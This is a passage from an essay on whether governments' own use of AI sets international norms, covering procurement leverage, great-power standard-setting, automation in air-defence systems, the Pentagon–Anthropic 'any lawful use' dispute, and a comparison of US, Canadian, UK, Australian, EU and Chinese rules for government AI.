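The market argument also explains less than it seems to about why governments copy EU laws. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels. A government may think the EU's rule is a good blueprint, the EU may promote the rule in international bodies, companies that already comply may lobby for it elsewhere so that local rivals face the same costs, or the EU may attach it to trade and other economic pressure. Lobbying depends most directly on the de facto effect, and they found it demonstrated for only one EU measure,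 an environmental management and auditing scheme. They considered economic pressure implausible for AI at the time. The remaining channels are promotion and the blueprint, and a government that adopts a blueprint because it expects good results is following an example. But that example is of a government regulating companies, so it is weak evidence about the influence of a government that restrains itself.

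### What a government can demand of its suppliers

Procurement gives a government's rules for its own AI use some influence abroad that they would otherwise lack, because suppliers sell to many governments. American purchases of office equipment are the best-documented case of procurement having this effect. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency created Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and other machines that automatically switch to a low-power sleep mode. Manufacturers largely ignored it until April 1993, when President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy only labelled computers, monitors and printers.

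His order, printed in the Federal Register as *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), cites both example and market power. It states that the government should "set an example" and that, as the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment, it could greatly speed up the move to efficient machines. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues, in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*, report that participation in Energy Star rose sharply almost immediately. Manufacturers feared losing federal sales, but they also expected other buyers to follow the government's lead.

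President Bush issued a similar order in 2001 on standby power, the electricity a device draws while switched off or idle. Where possible, agencies had to buy products that used one watt or less on standby. Harris and colleagues estimated that after five years the policy would save federal agencies about 230 gigawatt-hours a year and American consumers as a whole nearly 4,000, about 17 times as much. That ratio is believable because the improvement typically cost a dollar or less per device, so manufacturers had little reason to keep a wasteful version for other customers.

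It was still an estimate, and some of its authors worked for the purchasing programme. Payne, Cheung and Fisher (2014) write in *Evolution of Energy Efficiency Programs Over Time* that manufacturers adjusted their products, but that the programme no longer collected the data needed to measure any effect on the wider market. The programme had initially relaxed the limit for desktop computers to three watts because too few models met the original one, and it had no budget and little authority to check what agencies bought.

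The effect abroad is even harder to isolate. Efficient power supplies often work at different voltages, so manufacturers could sell the same design in many countries. But before Bush's order, the International Energy Agency was already co-ordinating a one-watt initiative. The EU also had its own voluntary agreements with industry, and the Japanese government and manufacturers had agreed to aim for one watt in many products by 2003. If a television sold in Paris in 2005 used less power than its predecessor, American purchasing, European policy and a shared international target could all have contributed.

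The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, has had a contract clause for AI in effect since 19 October 2026. A supplier must tell the government within seven days of a change that materially weakens a language model's safety guardrails, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government can run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend the model at any time.

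Suppliers have influence too. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft of the GSA's AI clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA then removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" and asked only for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate.

Whether such a clause helps people in other countries depends on whether it changes the product or only the contract. A computer with an efficient power supply is efficient in any country. But an AI company can promise seven days' notice to only one customer, and it can often configure the same model differently for each. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that procurement standards may harmonise high standards across borders. However, its main parallel is American regulators' clearance of medical devices, which a company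 needs to enter the market at all, whereas a company that dislikes a procurement clause can sell to other customers.

A government can also use its purchasing power against a supplier's own safety limits. Early in 2026, the US administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, an AI company. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the order followed a dispute in which the Department of Defense had reportedly demanded to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". A company that gave in to such a demand might find it harder to refuse the same demand from another government.

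### Great powers and the standards that last

The political scientist Daniel Drezner goes further than the Brussels effect. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay about his book *All Politics Is Global*, he argues that governments with large markets, then the United States and the EU, set the rules that others follow. He calls agreement among the great powers "necessary and sufficient" for effective global governance of an issue. Small states and campaigners can affect the process but seldom the outcome, because a great power that is losing in one organisation can move the issue to another or create a new one.

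Drug patents are the hardest of Drezner's cases. In 2001 Oxfam, Médecins Sans Frontières and other groups appeared to have won an international declaration that loosened patent enforcement for the sake of public health. The United States then signed bilateral trade agreements with stricter patent terms. He concludes that the campaign had only a temporary effect, and that the great powers later used the language of public health for their own ends.

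*All Politics Is Global* predicts rival standards when the great powers disagree. For example, the United States and the EU never settled their differences over genetically modified crops, and the rest of the world split between the two sets of rules. The great powers may also settle for "sham standards", which are too vague to enforce. Bach (2007), in a review of the book, gives the regulation of internet content as an example and notes that agreement should become rarer as China and India join the great powers.

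Drezner thinks agreement is least likely where existing rules protect people who cannot easily move or change their business, such as farmers, because they will fight hardest to keep them. A police force or welfare ministry that relies on AI is in much the same position. By his reasoning, the great powers will seldom agree on how governments should use AI, and a small country's good conduct will not make up for their disagreement.

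Bach admires Drezner's theory but points out that it rests on a few cases, all still developing when Drezner wrote. It also concerns economic regulation, where a government with a large market can withhold access to it. The landmine ban spread without the United States, and access to American customers had little to do with it. Drezner could reply that a ban without the United States is not effective governance. Finnemore and Sikkink would still call it a norm, so the two sides disagree partly about what counts as success.

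### Objections to the norm life cycle

Some critics find fault with the norm life cycle itself. Wikisum's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of notes by anonymous graduate students that carries a warning about its accuracy, accuses the two scholars of circular reasoning. They wrote that slavery would not have been possible unless people had believed it appropriate. If the existence of slavery is the only evidence for that belief, the belief cannot explain slavery. The objection is fair to that sentence but less so to their method, which keeps evidence of a norm separate from compliance with it. Researchers studying AI could easily make the same mistake by inferring a norm from the number of national registers and then using that norm to explain the registers.

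According to the same notes, domestic politics may matter throughout a norm's spread, not only at the beginning. Voters and campaigners who made their own government adopt a rule can then demand that it press other governments to do the same. Domestic coalitions in several countries may therefore be producing what looks like a cascade of international pressure.

Bloomfield argues in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015) that researchers mostly studied norms that succeeded, and so came to treat the states receiving them as passive and progress as normal. His "antipreneurs" defend the existing norm, and they have the advantage when it is well entrenched. When activists promoted global labour standards, for example, opponents, mainly in developing countries, called them a new form of protectionism that the North wanted to impose, and the activists largely failed.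 Governments could make the same objection to an AI rule that only large American suppliers can afford to meet.

States may also accept a norm in altered form. Bloomfield cites Amitav Acharya's research on South East Asian countries, which adapted a norm of co-operative security to suit their regional organisation. They did little to implement another norm, that of pressing each other on human rights, because it conflicted with their long-standing rule against interference.

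García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, objects to the final stage of the norm life cycle, in which compliance becomes almost automatic. She argues that people continue to dispute a norm after accepting it, and she adds a fourth stage, regression, for norms that become obsolete, change or give way to others. Her test case is the ban on torture. If governments can still dispute that ban, they can certainly dispute a requirement for AI impact assessments, even after every ministry has followed it for ten years.

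These objections suggest that a cascade of good conduct is less likely, but they do not show that markets or power would spread safety norms better. Organised opponents can resist both a rich country's rules and its example, as the long stalemate over genetically modified crops shows.

### How the two views could be told apart

If power, markets and shared problems matter most, a leading government's own conduct should make little difference to whether others adopt its rules. A European rule, for instance, should spread about as far whether or not European agencies follow it. If example matters, governments should be more willing to adopt practices they have seen working, especially when the leading government has made sacrifices to follow them.

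Small countries offer another test of whether power or example matters more. Canada and New Zealand have markets too small to make foreign governments adjust, so Drezner would expect few governments to follow their rules unless a great power adopted them. If example matters more, a small country with a good record could have many followers.

If a template explains why governments adopt similar rules, we would expect them to follow its wording even where it differs from the leader's rule, and to act after its publication, however long ago the leader acted. If a shared problem is the cause, we would expect governments to act after failures at home, including governments whose officials know nothing of the leader's rule.

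The sceptics' view also implies that some safety practices will spread much further than others. Suppliers can build activity logs and test reports into a product and sell it everywhere, but they cannot provide an independent appeals process or make an agency publish a list of the AI systems it uses. Sceptics would struggle to explain it if countries with no template to follow, no loan to qualify for and no recent scandal adopted such duties and copied the leading state's unusual wording.

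## The case that whatever states do with AI sets the standard, high or low

A government that sets an example or uses its market power usually wants other states to adopt a particular practice. But governments may also set standards for one another, good or bad, simply by using AI, even if they don't mean to. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) makes this argument about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

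Bode and Huelss object that scholars who use accounts such as the norm life cycle look for norms only in public argument. Militaries have designed, tested and operated weapons with some autonomous functions for decades. Bode and Huelss argue that in doing so, militaries have already begun to settle how much a person has to do in operating these weapons, with little or no debate.

Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, about what is morally right, from procedural norms, about what works in a particular organisation. A crew that lets a computer choose targets because missiles arrive too quickly for people to react is following a procedural norm. Over time, what is efficient can come to seem right, especially when it also protects a country's own troops. Other militaries then feel competitive pressure to do the same, but they may adopt an idea of acceptable conduct along with the weapon.

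The 2018 article is mostly theoretical. The best evidence for it comes from air-defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 of these systems and looks closely at accidents involving four of them.

### What an air-defence operator does

During the Second World War, naval gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand, though some gunsights corrected their aim automatically. Faster aircraft and missiles then left crews less time to react. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967, the US Navy developed Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect and fire at targets by itself in automatic mode. By 2017, more than 850 had been built for over twenty states.

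In a typical modern system, an engagement goes as follows:

1. Radar detects an object, and a computer calculates its speed and course.
2. The system checks the object against the zones in which it may fire, which take account of the known flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also send a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The operators consult their rules of engagement, and they and the system assess whether the object is a threat.
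3. If there are several targets, the computer ranks them by criteria that people programmed in advance.
4. In manual mode, the operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, the system can fire by itself within preset limits, and the operator supervises and can abort the attack.

Bode and Watts measure the operator's role on a five-step scale based on the work of Noel Sharkey. At the highest level of control, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack. At the next level, the person chooses from a list of targets the computer suggests. Below that, the computer selects the target and the person must approve it. Lower still, the person has only a limited time to veto the attack. At the lowest level, nobody is involved.

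Requiring an operator to approve an attack can differ little in practice from letting the operator veto it. An operator who must approve an attack within seconds has little more time to think than one who can only stop it. The Russian-made Tor-M1 can reportedly launch a missile eight seconds after identifying a target.

The operator therefore has fewer but harder tasks. Most of the job is watching a screen, but in an emergency the operator has to know what is happening in the sky, understand how the computer classified the target and be able to question its answer. Bode and Watts treat these three abilities as prerequisites for meaningful human control, a contested standard for how far a person must understand and direct a weapon's use of force. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013. Bode says in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that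 people take comfort in having a human "in the loop", but that this person may not understand the situation at the time.

An accident in July 1988 shows how this can happen. The American cruiser Vincennes, which had a computerised combat system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order four minutes after the plane first appeared on radar. His crew had told him that it was descending towards the ship, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. The mistake seems to have arisen partly because Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American plane landing on an aircraft carrier. The captain did not know this. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and decided that the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

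### How the smaller role became normal

Pentagon investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. The Navy then spent seven years on research and changed the system's displays. Bode and Watts argue that militaries have generally responded to accidents this way, adjusting equipment and procedures without asking whether they should keep automating the operator's work.

In another example, Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. These were two of the Patriot's eleven engagements, a rate the US Army called "unacceptable". Afterwards, crews needed specific permission from the Air Force before firing, and their training became slightly longer. This was a real restriction, but it didn't change what the operator could see or understand.

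When an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, Iran's leaders blamed human error. The operator had tried to get authorisation but could not reach his superiors, and he had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts think that blaming the operator distracts from how the technology structures the decision. If investigators blame the operator after each accident, new crews will learn that the operator's role is normal.

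Some opponents of autonomous weapons have accepted it too. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against such weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control. It reasoned that they operate within tight limits, target munitions, not people, and let a human override them. Bode and Watts reply that an override is little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it. But none of the accidents they examine in detail involved Phalanx or Iron Dome, so the Campaign may be right about those two systems even if Bode and Watts are right about Aegis and Patriot.

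Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, disagrees more fundamentally. He argues that militaries can legitimately use weapons that nobody supervises at the moment of attack, and keep clear lines of control and responsibility, if they set operational limits and targeting criteria beforehand. Bode and Watts agree that such limits contribute to human control but consider the operator's judgement decisive. If Wood is right, the overall standard is not necessarily low just because air-defence crews have less to do.

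### Norms from practice and norms from debate

Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, distinguishes norms that states develop through public debate from those that emerge as militaries design weapons, train personnel and operate the equipment. Debate usually leaves speeches and drafts that show who wanted what. Practice often takes place out of public view, and repetition makes an arrangement seem normal and eventually proper. In the norm life cycle, people argue first and conform out of habit later, but with norms that emerge from practice the habit comes first, and diplomats may discover it only when they try to write a rule.

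Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. They broadly agree that humans must remain in control of the use of force. But Bode finds that participants do not examine how much control existing weapons allow. Some ignore those weapons, some treat autonomy as a problem for the future, and others praise existing systems as good examples. If states agreed on a treaty requiring "human control" without defining it, militaries could claim to comply by doing what their air-defence crews already do.

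Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, compared how China, Russia and the United States had approached autonomous weapons up to early 2023. China supported a ban, but only on weapons that met a very narrow definition. A weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill regardless of the circumstances, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon. Meanwhile, China was developing loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target. Some could reportedly identify and locate targets themselves.

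Russia opposed any new rules. Its diplomats argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons were too far off to regulate, but they also cited experience with existing systems as evidence that autonomy has benefits. They wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.

A 2012 Pentagon directive required that US commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats described "appropriate" as a flexible term and opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. They also presented the Phalanx and Aegis naval defense systems as models of how people and machines should work together, although the USS Vincennes was using Aegis when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

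The three governments disagreed in public, but each left itself free to keep developing such weapons. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one of the three could block a treaty. Bode and colleagues conclude that without agreed rules, what states do will keep shaping the norm.

Their comparison covers diplomatic positions and weapons programmes, but not how much time or information a Chinese or Russian operator has. The fullest accounts of operators at work concern American crews, so it is uncertain whether militaries share a standard for the operator's role. If they do, they may have reached it separately. Every navy faces the same problem of missiles that arrive within seconds, and each could automate its defences without taking another navy's conduct as permission.

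### Does doing something mean approving of it?

People often do things they think are wrong or have never thought about, so practice alone cannot show that anyone considers the conduct proper. Bode and Huelss reject Finnemore and Sikkink's separation of norms from behaviour, so their argument risks being circular.

Part of the disagreement is about what "norm" means. Bode counts what people regard as normal or functionally suitable as a kind of norm, and on that definition routine conduct is good evidence of one. But a norm in this weaker sense puts less pressure on other states. A navy that gave its operators more time than other navies do would be unusual, but nobody would necessarily think worse of it.

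For air defence, there is also some evidence of approval, most clearly the American endorsement of Phalanx and Aegis, which diplomats offered as models. In November 2014, Lord Astor, answering for the British Ministry of Defence, told the House of Lords that a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons, even with the few defensive systems, such as Phalanx, that found targets without a human.

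His answer only partly supports Bode and Huelss. He treated letting a machine find the target as acceptable, but he presented this as an exception and stressed that a person still made the final decision. Like the American explanations for keeping landmines in Korea, his answer suggests that the government recognised a norm, here one of human control. Practice seems to have lowered the standard for what governments count as control without removing the expectation that they should have it.

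In principle, practice could also raise standards. Bode and Huelss note that officers have been reluctant to hand attack decisions to software, and that the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after investing heavily in them. But this restraint is harder to copy. A foreign navy can buy a Phalanx and train its crews on it, whereas it may never hear of a programme the Pentagon abandoned. Faster weapons also offer an advantage in battle, which slower approval procedures can reduce. In weapons, at least, practice is therefore more likely to spread low standards than high ones. Something similar could happen in a welfare office whose staff have only seconds to approve each fraud warning from a computer, but Bode and her co-authors studied only weapons.

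### When practice becomes law

International law deals with this objection by requiring separate proof of approval. The statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as evidence of "a general practice accepted as law". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained these two conditions, general practice and acceptance as law, in its 2018 conclusions on identifying customary international law.

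The practice must be general, meaning widespread, representative and consistent among states. It need not have lasted for any particular length of time. Both words and physical acts can count as practice, and a failure to act can also count in some circumstances.

States must also follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, rather than out of convenience or habit. The Commission requires evidence for each condition, so the number of states using automatic air defences can't alone show that they believe the law permits or requires this. Evidence of that belief can include public statements, government legal opinions, diplomatic letters, court decisions and treaties.

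Official publications can also be evidence that a state accepts a practice as law, so a policy memorandum could help if it stated that international law required a safeguard. Memoranda on government AI rarely include such a statement. The American guidance of March 2024, for example, was purely domestic policy, so its repeal broke no promise to another state. Voluntary declarations on military AI are similarly weak evidence when the governments that endorse them say they are not legally binding.

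A secret practice is even less likely to meet the second condition. According to the Commission's commentary, other states must know of a practice before it can help form customary law. Their silence may count as acceptance, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Navies' use of Phalanx is public knowledge, but a foreign government can hardly protest training methods or targeting software it has never seen.

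Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, accepts that the practices she studies, such as American drone strikes against suspected terrorists, do not meet the legal test. The United States has defended its strikes as self-defence, but few states carry out such strikes, and Bode thinks it highly unlikely that the United States or Israel would accept that every state has a right to do so. The strikes may still have made this use of force seem more normal.

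Bode describes two ways practice could affect the law on human control. It could gradually change how states interpret existing rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Or the rules could stay the same while militaries followed a lower standard in practice. She points out that no provision of the law of armed conflict expressly requires weapons to remain under human control. None was needed until recently, because people had always made the decision to use force.

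### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

This gap in the law matters for the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

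On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. The majority found "ample support" for the decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The company also argues that the ruling conflicts with one by a federal court in California on a parallel designation.

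The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling stands for now.

The judges decided whether a 2018 American procurement law allowed the department to exclude a supplier, not whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are proper. The department's demand shows that it will not accept supplier limits stricter than the law, but it does not show that the department uses Claude for either purpose. Since the law of armed conflict does not expressly require human control, an "any lawful use" term leaves the department considerable freedom to decide how much control is enough.

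Hegseth's January order fits the argument about practice better than the court case does. If officials put the same term into one contract after another, suppliers may come to regard it as normal and stop proposing limits of their own. The ruling could add to the pressure. Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that American firms risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But the dispute has been unusually public, with a named minister, published reasons and a dissenting judge, unlike the quiet routines of air-defence crews.

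It also falls well short of customary law, because it concerns one government over less than a year and the department relied on a domestic statute, not a right under international law.

Whether any other government has cited or copied the American position is unclear. A government that did so openly might be accused of double standards if it also urged restraint on others, and a defence ministry could put the same term into a confidential contract without anyone abroad noticing. Better evidence would be similar wording in another country's published procurement terms, or a minister citing the American case when a supplier refused a demand. Without such evidence, the dispute is evidence of American policy but not of an international norm.

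## National rules for government AI compared, and how long they last

Rules for a government's own use of AI mostly cover civilian work, so they largely exclude military AI of the kind the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. Any example a government sets through these rules depends on what duties it gives its agencies and how well they carry them out, and both vary a good deal between countries.

The current American rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which Russell Vought signed as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Canada's rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains which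 systems they cover. Australia's revised policy took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Implementation* (2025).

Britain has no single set of rules. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of certain tools, its *AI Playbook* (2025) offers advice, and data protection law covers automated decisions in general. The EU's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its economic planning agency jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which cover only large models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

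| | Legal status | What triggers the strict duties | Testing before use | Impact assessment | Human review or appeal | Public disclosure | Defence and intelligence | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Binds agencies; a new administration can replace it | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights, services or safety | Required | Required, with an internal reviewer | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Yearly list of uses; summaries of waivers | National security systems excluded; intelligence agencies exempt from the strict duties | Agency must stop using the system |
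| Canada | Binds most federal departments | Automation makes or supports a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests; duties rise over four levels | Required, including for bias | Required for every covered system | A person makes the final decision at the top two levels; clients learn how to challenge it | Assessment published before launch | National security systems and the Armed Forces outside | Measures under the Financial Administration Act |
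| United Kingdom | Publication standard mandatory for central departments; otherwise guidance and general law | Tool significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or deals with the public directly | Advised | Required for high-risk use of personal data | Human intervention in significant, fully automated decisions | A record for each covered tool | Departments can withhold records on security grounds | No penalty in the standard; the data protection regulator can act |
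| Australia | Mandatory for core federal agencies | Any of five criteria, such as material influence on administrative decisions; more duties if high-risk | Agreed safeguards in place before launch | Required for every use in scope | Ordinary review of government decisions | A general statement from each agency; the register of uses is internal | Outside, but may adopt the policy voluntarily | No specific penalty |
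| European Union | Law, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply | Use appears on a list that includes eligibility for essential benefits | Required of the supplier | Public bodies assess effects on fundamental rights | Human oversight; right to an explanation | EU database, partly closed for police and migration | Excluded | Fines; each member state decides how far to fine its own authorities |
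| China | A "basic reference", alongside binding rules on generative AI | No risk threshold | Expected | Safety assessment under other rules | Model may only assist; no appeal right | Labels and warnings; no public register | Secrecy rules govern classified systems | No specific penalty |

The EU's rules have the strongest legal basis, but agencies have the least experience of following them. The AI Act became law in August 2024, and some of its bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, officials from other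 countries who want to copy these duties cannot visit an agency that has had to follow them.

Australia is only slightly further ahead. The 2025 version of its rules was the first to require assessments of individual uses. The Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* gives agencies a year to begin them and until 30 April 2027 to deal with systems they already use. For a high-risk use, the agency must inform the Digital Transformation Agency, put a board or senior executive in charge, and review the system at least once a year. All staff must complete training within 12 months, according to ACS (2025), Australia's professional body for computing.

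China's guidelines encourage departments to use large models for reviewing paperwork, analysing surveillance footage, helping law enforcement and assessing policies. County governments should in principle use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. Departments must test a model before launch, monitor it afterwards and label its output, and they must treat it as "supportive", with officials still doing the work it assists. Several of these steps are similar to those in Canada and Australia. But their stated purpose in China is mainly to protect state secrets, control content and safeguard the government's credibility, and the guidelines give people harmed by a model no right to appeal. States could therefore agree that a proper government tests its AI without agreeing on what it owes the people affected.

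### A fraud score in two countries

Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that scores each claim by how likely it is to be fraudulent, and investigators open the highest-scoring claims first.

An American agency would first check whether the tool counts as AI. A tool trained on past fraud cases does, unlike software that only follows rules written by people. Vought's memorandum lists fraud detection among the uses presumed to be "high-impact", which triggers the strict duties. The presumption applies only when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision, and an official can set it aside by sending the agency's chief AI officer a written explanation. The official might argue that the score only decides which files people read first. The memorandum makes that argument harder by stating that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but the agency still makes the judgement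 itself.

If the presumption stands, the agency has to do the following:

1. Test the tool before relying on it. If the supplier will not hand over the code, the agency can run sample claims through the tool and study the results.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, data, costs and expected benefits, and its effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who did not help to develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
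3. Train the investigators to interpret the scores, arrange suitable human oversight and monitor the tool for harmful effects after launch.
4. Offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and let users and the public send feedback.

An agency that has not taken these steps must stop using the tool, unless its chief AI officer has granted a waiver. The officer can reclassify the tool or revoke a waiver at any time, and OMB can ask to see the paperwork. A claimant who has lost benefits can appeal that decision but can't go to court to enforce the memorandum, which states that it creates no rights for the public. Therefore, only executive branch officials have the power to stop the tool, and most of them work for the agency that bought it.

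Canadian officials would find it harder to argue that the tool is exempt. The Government of Canada's list of covered uses includes estimating the probability of fraud in a financial transaction. Its rules cover any score that an officer sees while making a decision, even if the officer has the final say, and can cover a tool that runs on fixed rules if it replaces human judgement. A pilot on real claims is covered too, whereas an American agency can exempt a small, short pilot with its chief AI officer's approval.

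The department then completes Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire. The risk answers add up to at most 169 points, and the Government of Canada converts the total into a percentage and one of four impact levels. If the fraud tool scores 96 points, or 57 per cent, it falls in Level III, "high impact". If the department earns at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points, it may deduct 15 per cent from the risk score, which lowers it to about 48 per cent and moves the tool to Level II.

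Under the version of the directive archived in 2024, a person must make the final decision at Level III, and the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, must approve the system before it starts. Someone refused a benefit must also receive an explanation with the decision. At Level II, the system may issue decisions without direct human involvement, and the deputy head doesn't have to approve it. At both levels, the department must publish the assessment, test for bias, tell clients about the automation and have a qualified expert review the system.

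The scoring can give a department that knows little about its supplier's product a lower risk level than one that has investigated it thoroughly, because officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before launch, when they should know more, but they still answer the questions themselves.

Several people could stop the Canadian tool. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for meeting the requirements, the deputy head can refuse approval at Level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, decides at Level IV. A department that cannot meet a requirement has to ask a government-wide review board for an exception. In the United States, the agency's own chief AI officer grants waivers and only has to report them to OMB. Canada's rules are stricter on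 this point and cover more systems, but the paperwork described earlier suggests that departments were slow to apply them.

### What the definitions leave out

These rules might not have covered the scandals that gave governments a reason to write them. Australia's Robodebt debt scheme mostly averaged people's annual income over the year and treated any mismatch with what they had reported as a possible debt, which takes arithmetic but no machine learning. The American memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The Australian Government's *Appendix A* explains that its policy uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system "infers" how to produce its output, so the policy might not cover a new Robodebt either. Canada's directive covers rules-based systems but exempts those that only automate calculations, and officials could argue about whether that exemption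 would apply to Robodebt.

Canada's directive also has a gap that matters for cases like the Dutch scandal, in which the tax authority ran the child benefit scheme. The directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays Canada's main child benefit, because the law that created the agency exempts it. The agency may still agree to follow the directive. But a foreign government that copied the directive's scope without noticing this exemption could leave out the office whose mistakes it most feared.

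Governments might reasonably reply that other law covers such cases, since courts can overturn an unlawful debt whether a spreadsheet or a neural network calculated it, and that a definition broad enough to cover every formula would overload agencies with assessments. But courts usually act after people have paid, while testing and assessment in advance are supposed to prevent those payments.

### Defence and intelligence stay outside

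These governments may agree most widely on what to exclude from their rules. In the United States, the memorandum does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the strict duties, though OMB encourages them to comply, and neither they nor the Department of Defense has to publish a list of individual uses. The list of presumed high-impact uses includes attacks that could seriously injure people, but the strict duties will seldom apply to weapons because American law treats equipment that is integral to a weapon as a national security system.

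Canada's directive binds the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces, which do not meet the legal definition of a department. It also excludes national security systems, but the Government of Canada tells departments that use such systems for decisions about people to follow as many of the requirements as security allows. It notes that some departments can publish an impact assessment without revealing secrets. A department could, for instance, test a border-screening tool for bias without disclosing how the tool works.

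The first version of Australia's policy did not apply to AI in the defence portfolio (Australian Government, 2024). The current version lets Defence and the intelligence agencies adopt parts of it. It does not cover the intelligence work of the Federal Police and the Department of Home Affairs. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them.

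These exemptions have practical reasons. An army can't publish the weaknesses of its targeting software, and separate policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, address some of the same issues. But because of the exemptions, foreign officials can learn almost nothing about how any of these states tests a system for choosing military targets, even though they can find out how Canada expects its benefits staff to handle a fraud score. If the conduct of powerful militaries sets standards by itself, as Bode and Huelss argue, own-use rules do little to raise those standards. By exempting security agencies, the rules may even help establish a norm that these agencies are free to write their own rules.

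### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

In March 2024, memorandum M-24-10 created two categories of AI that required extra care. "Rights-impacting" systems affected matters such as civil liberties, housing or access to services, and "safety-impacting" systems could endanger people, the environment or critical infrastructure. Agencies had to assess, test and monitor both kinds, obtain an independent evaluation, train staff and tell the public in plain language that they were using the system. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to check for and reduce discrimination, notify people affected by a negative decision, and give people ways to opt out and to have a human consider their case.

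The Trump administration replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025, a year and six days after it appeared. Its main safeguards had been mandatory for only about four months. The new memorandum gave agencies another 365 days to comply, which moved the effective deadline from December 2024 to April 2026.

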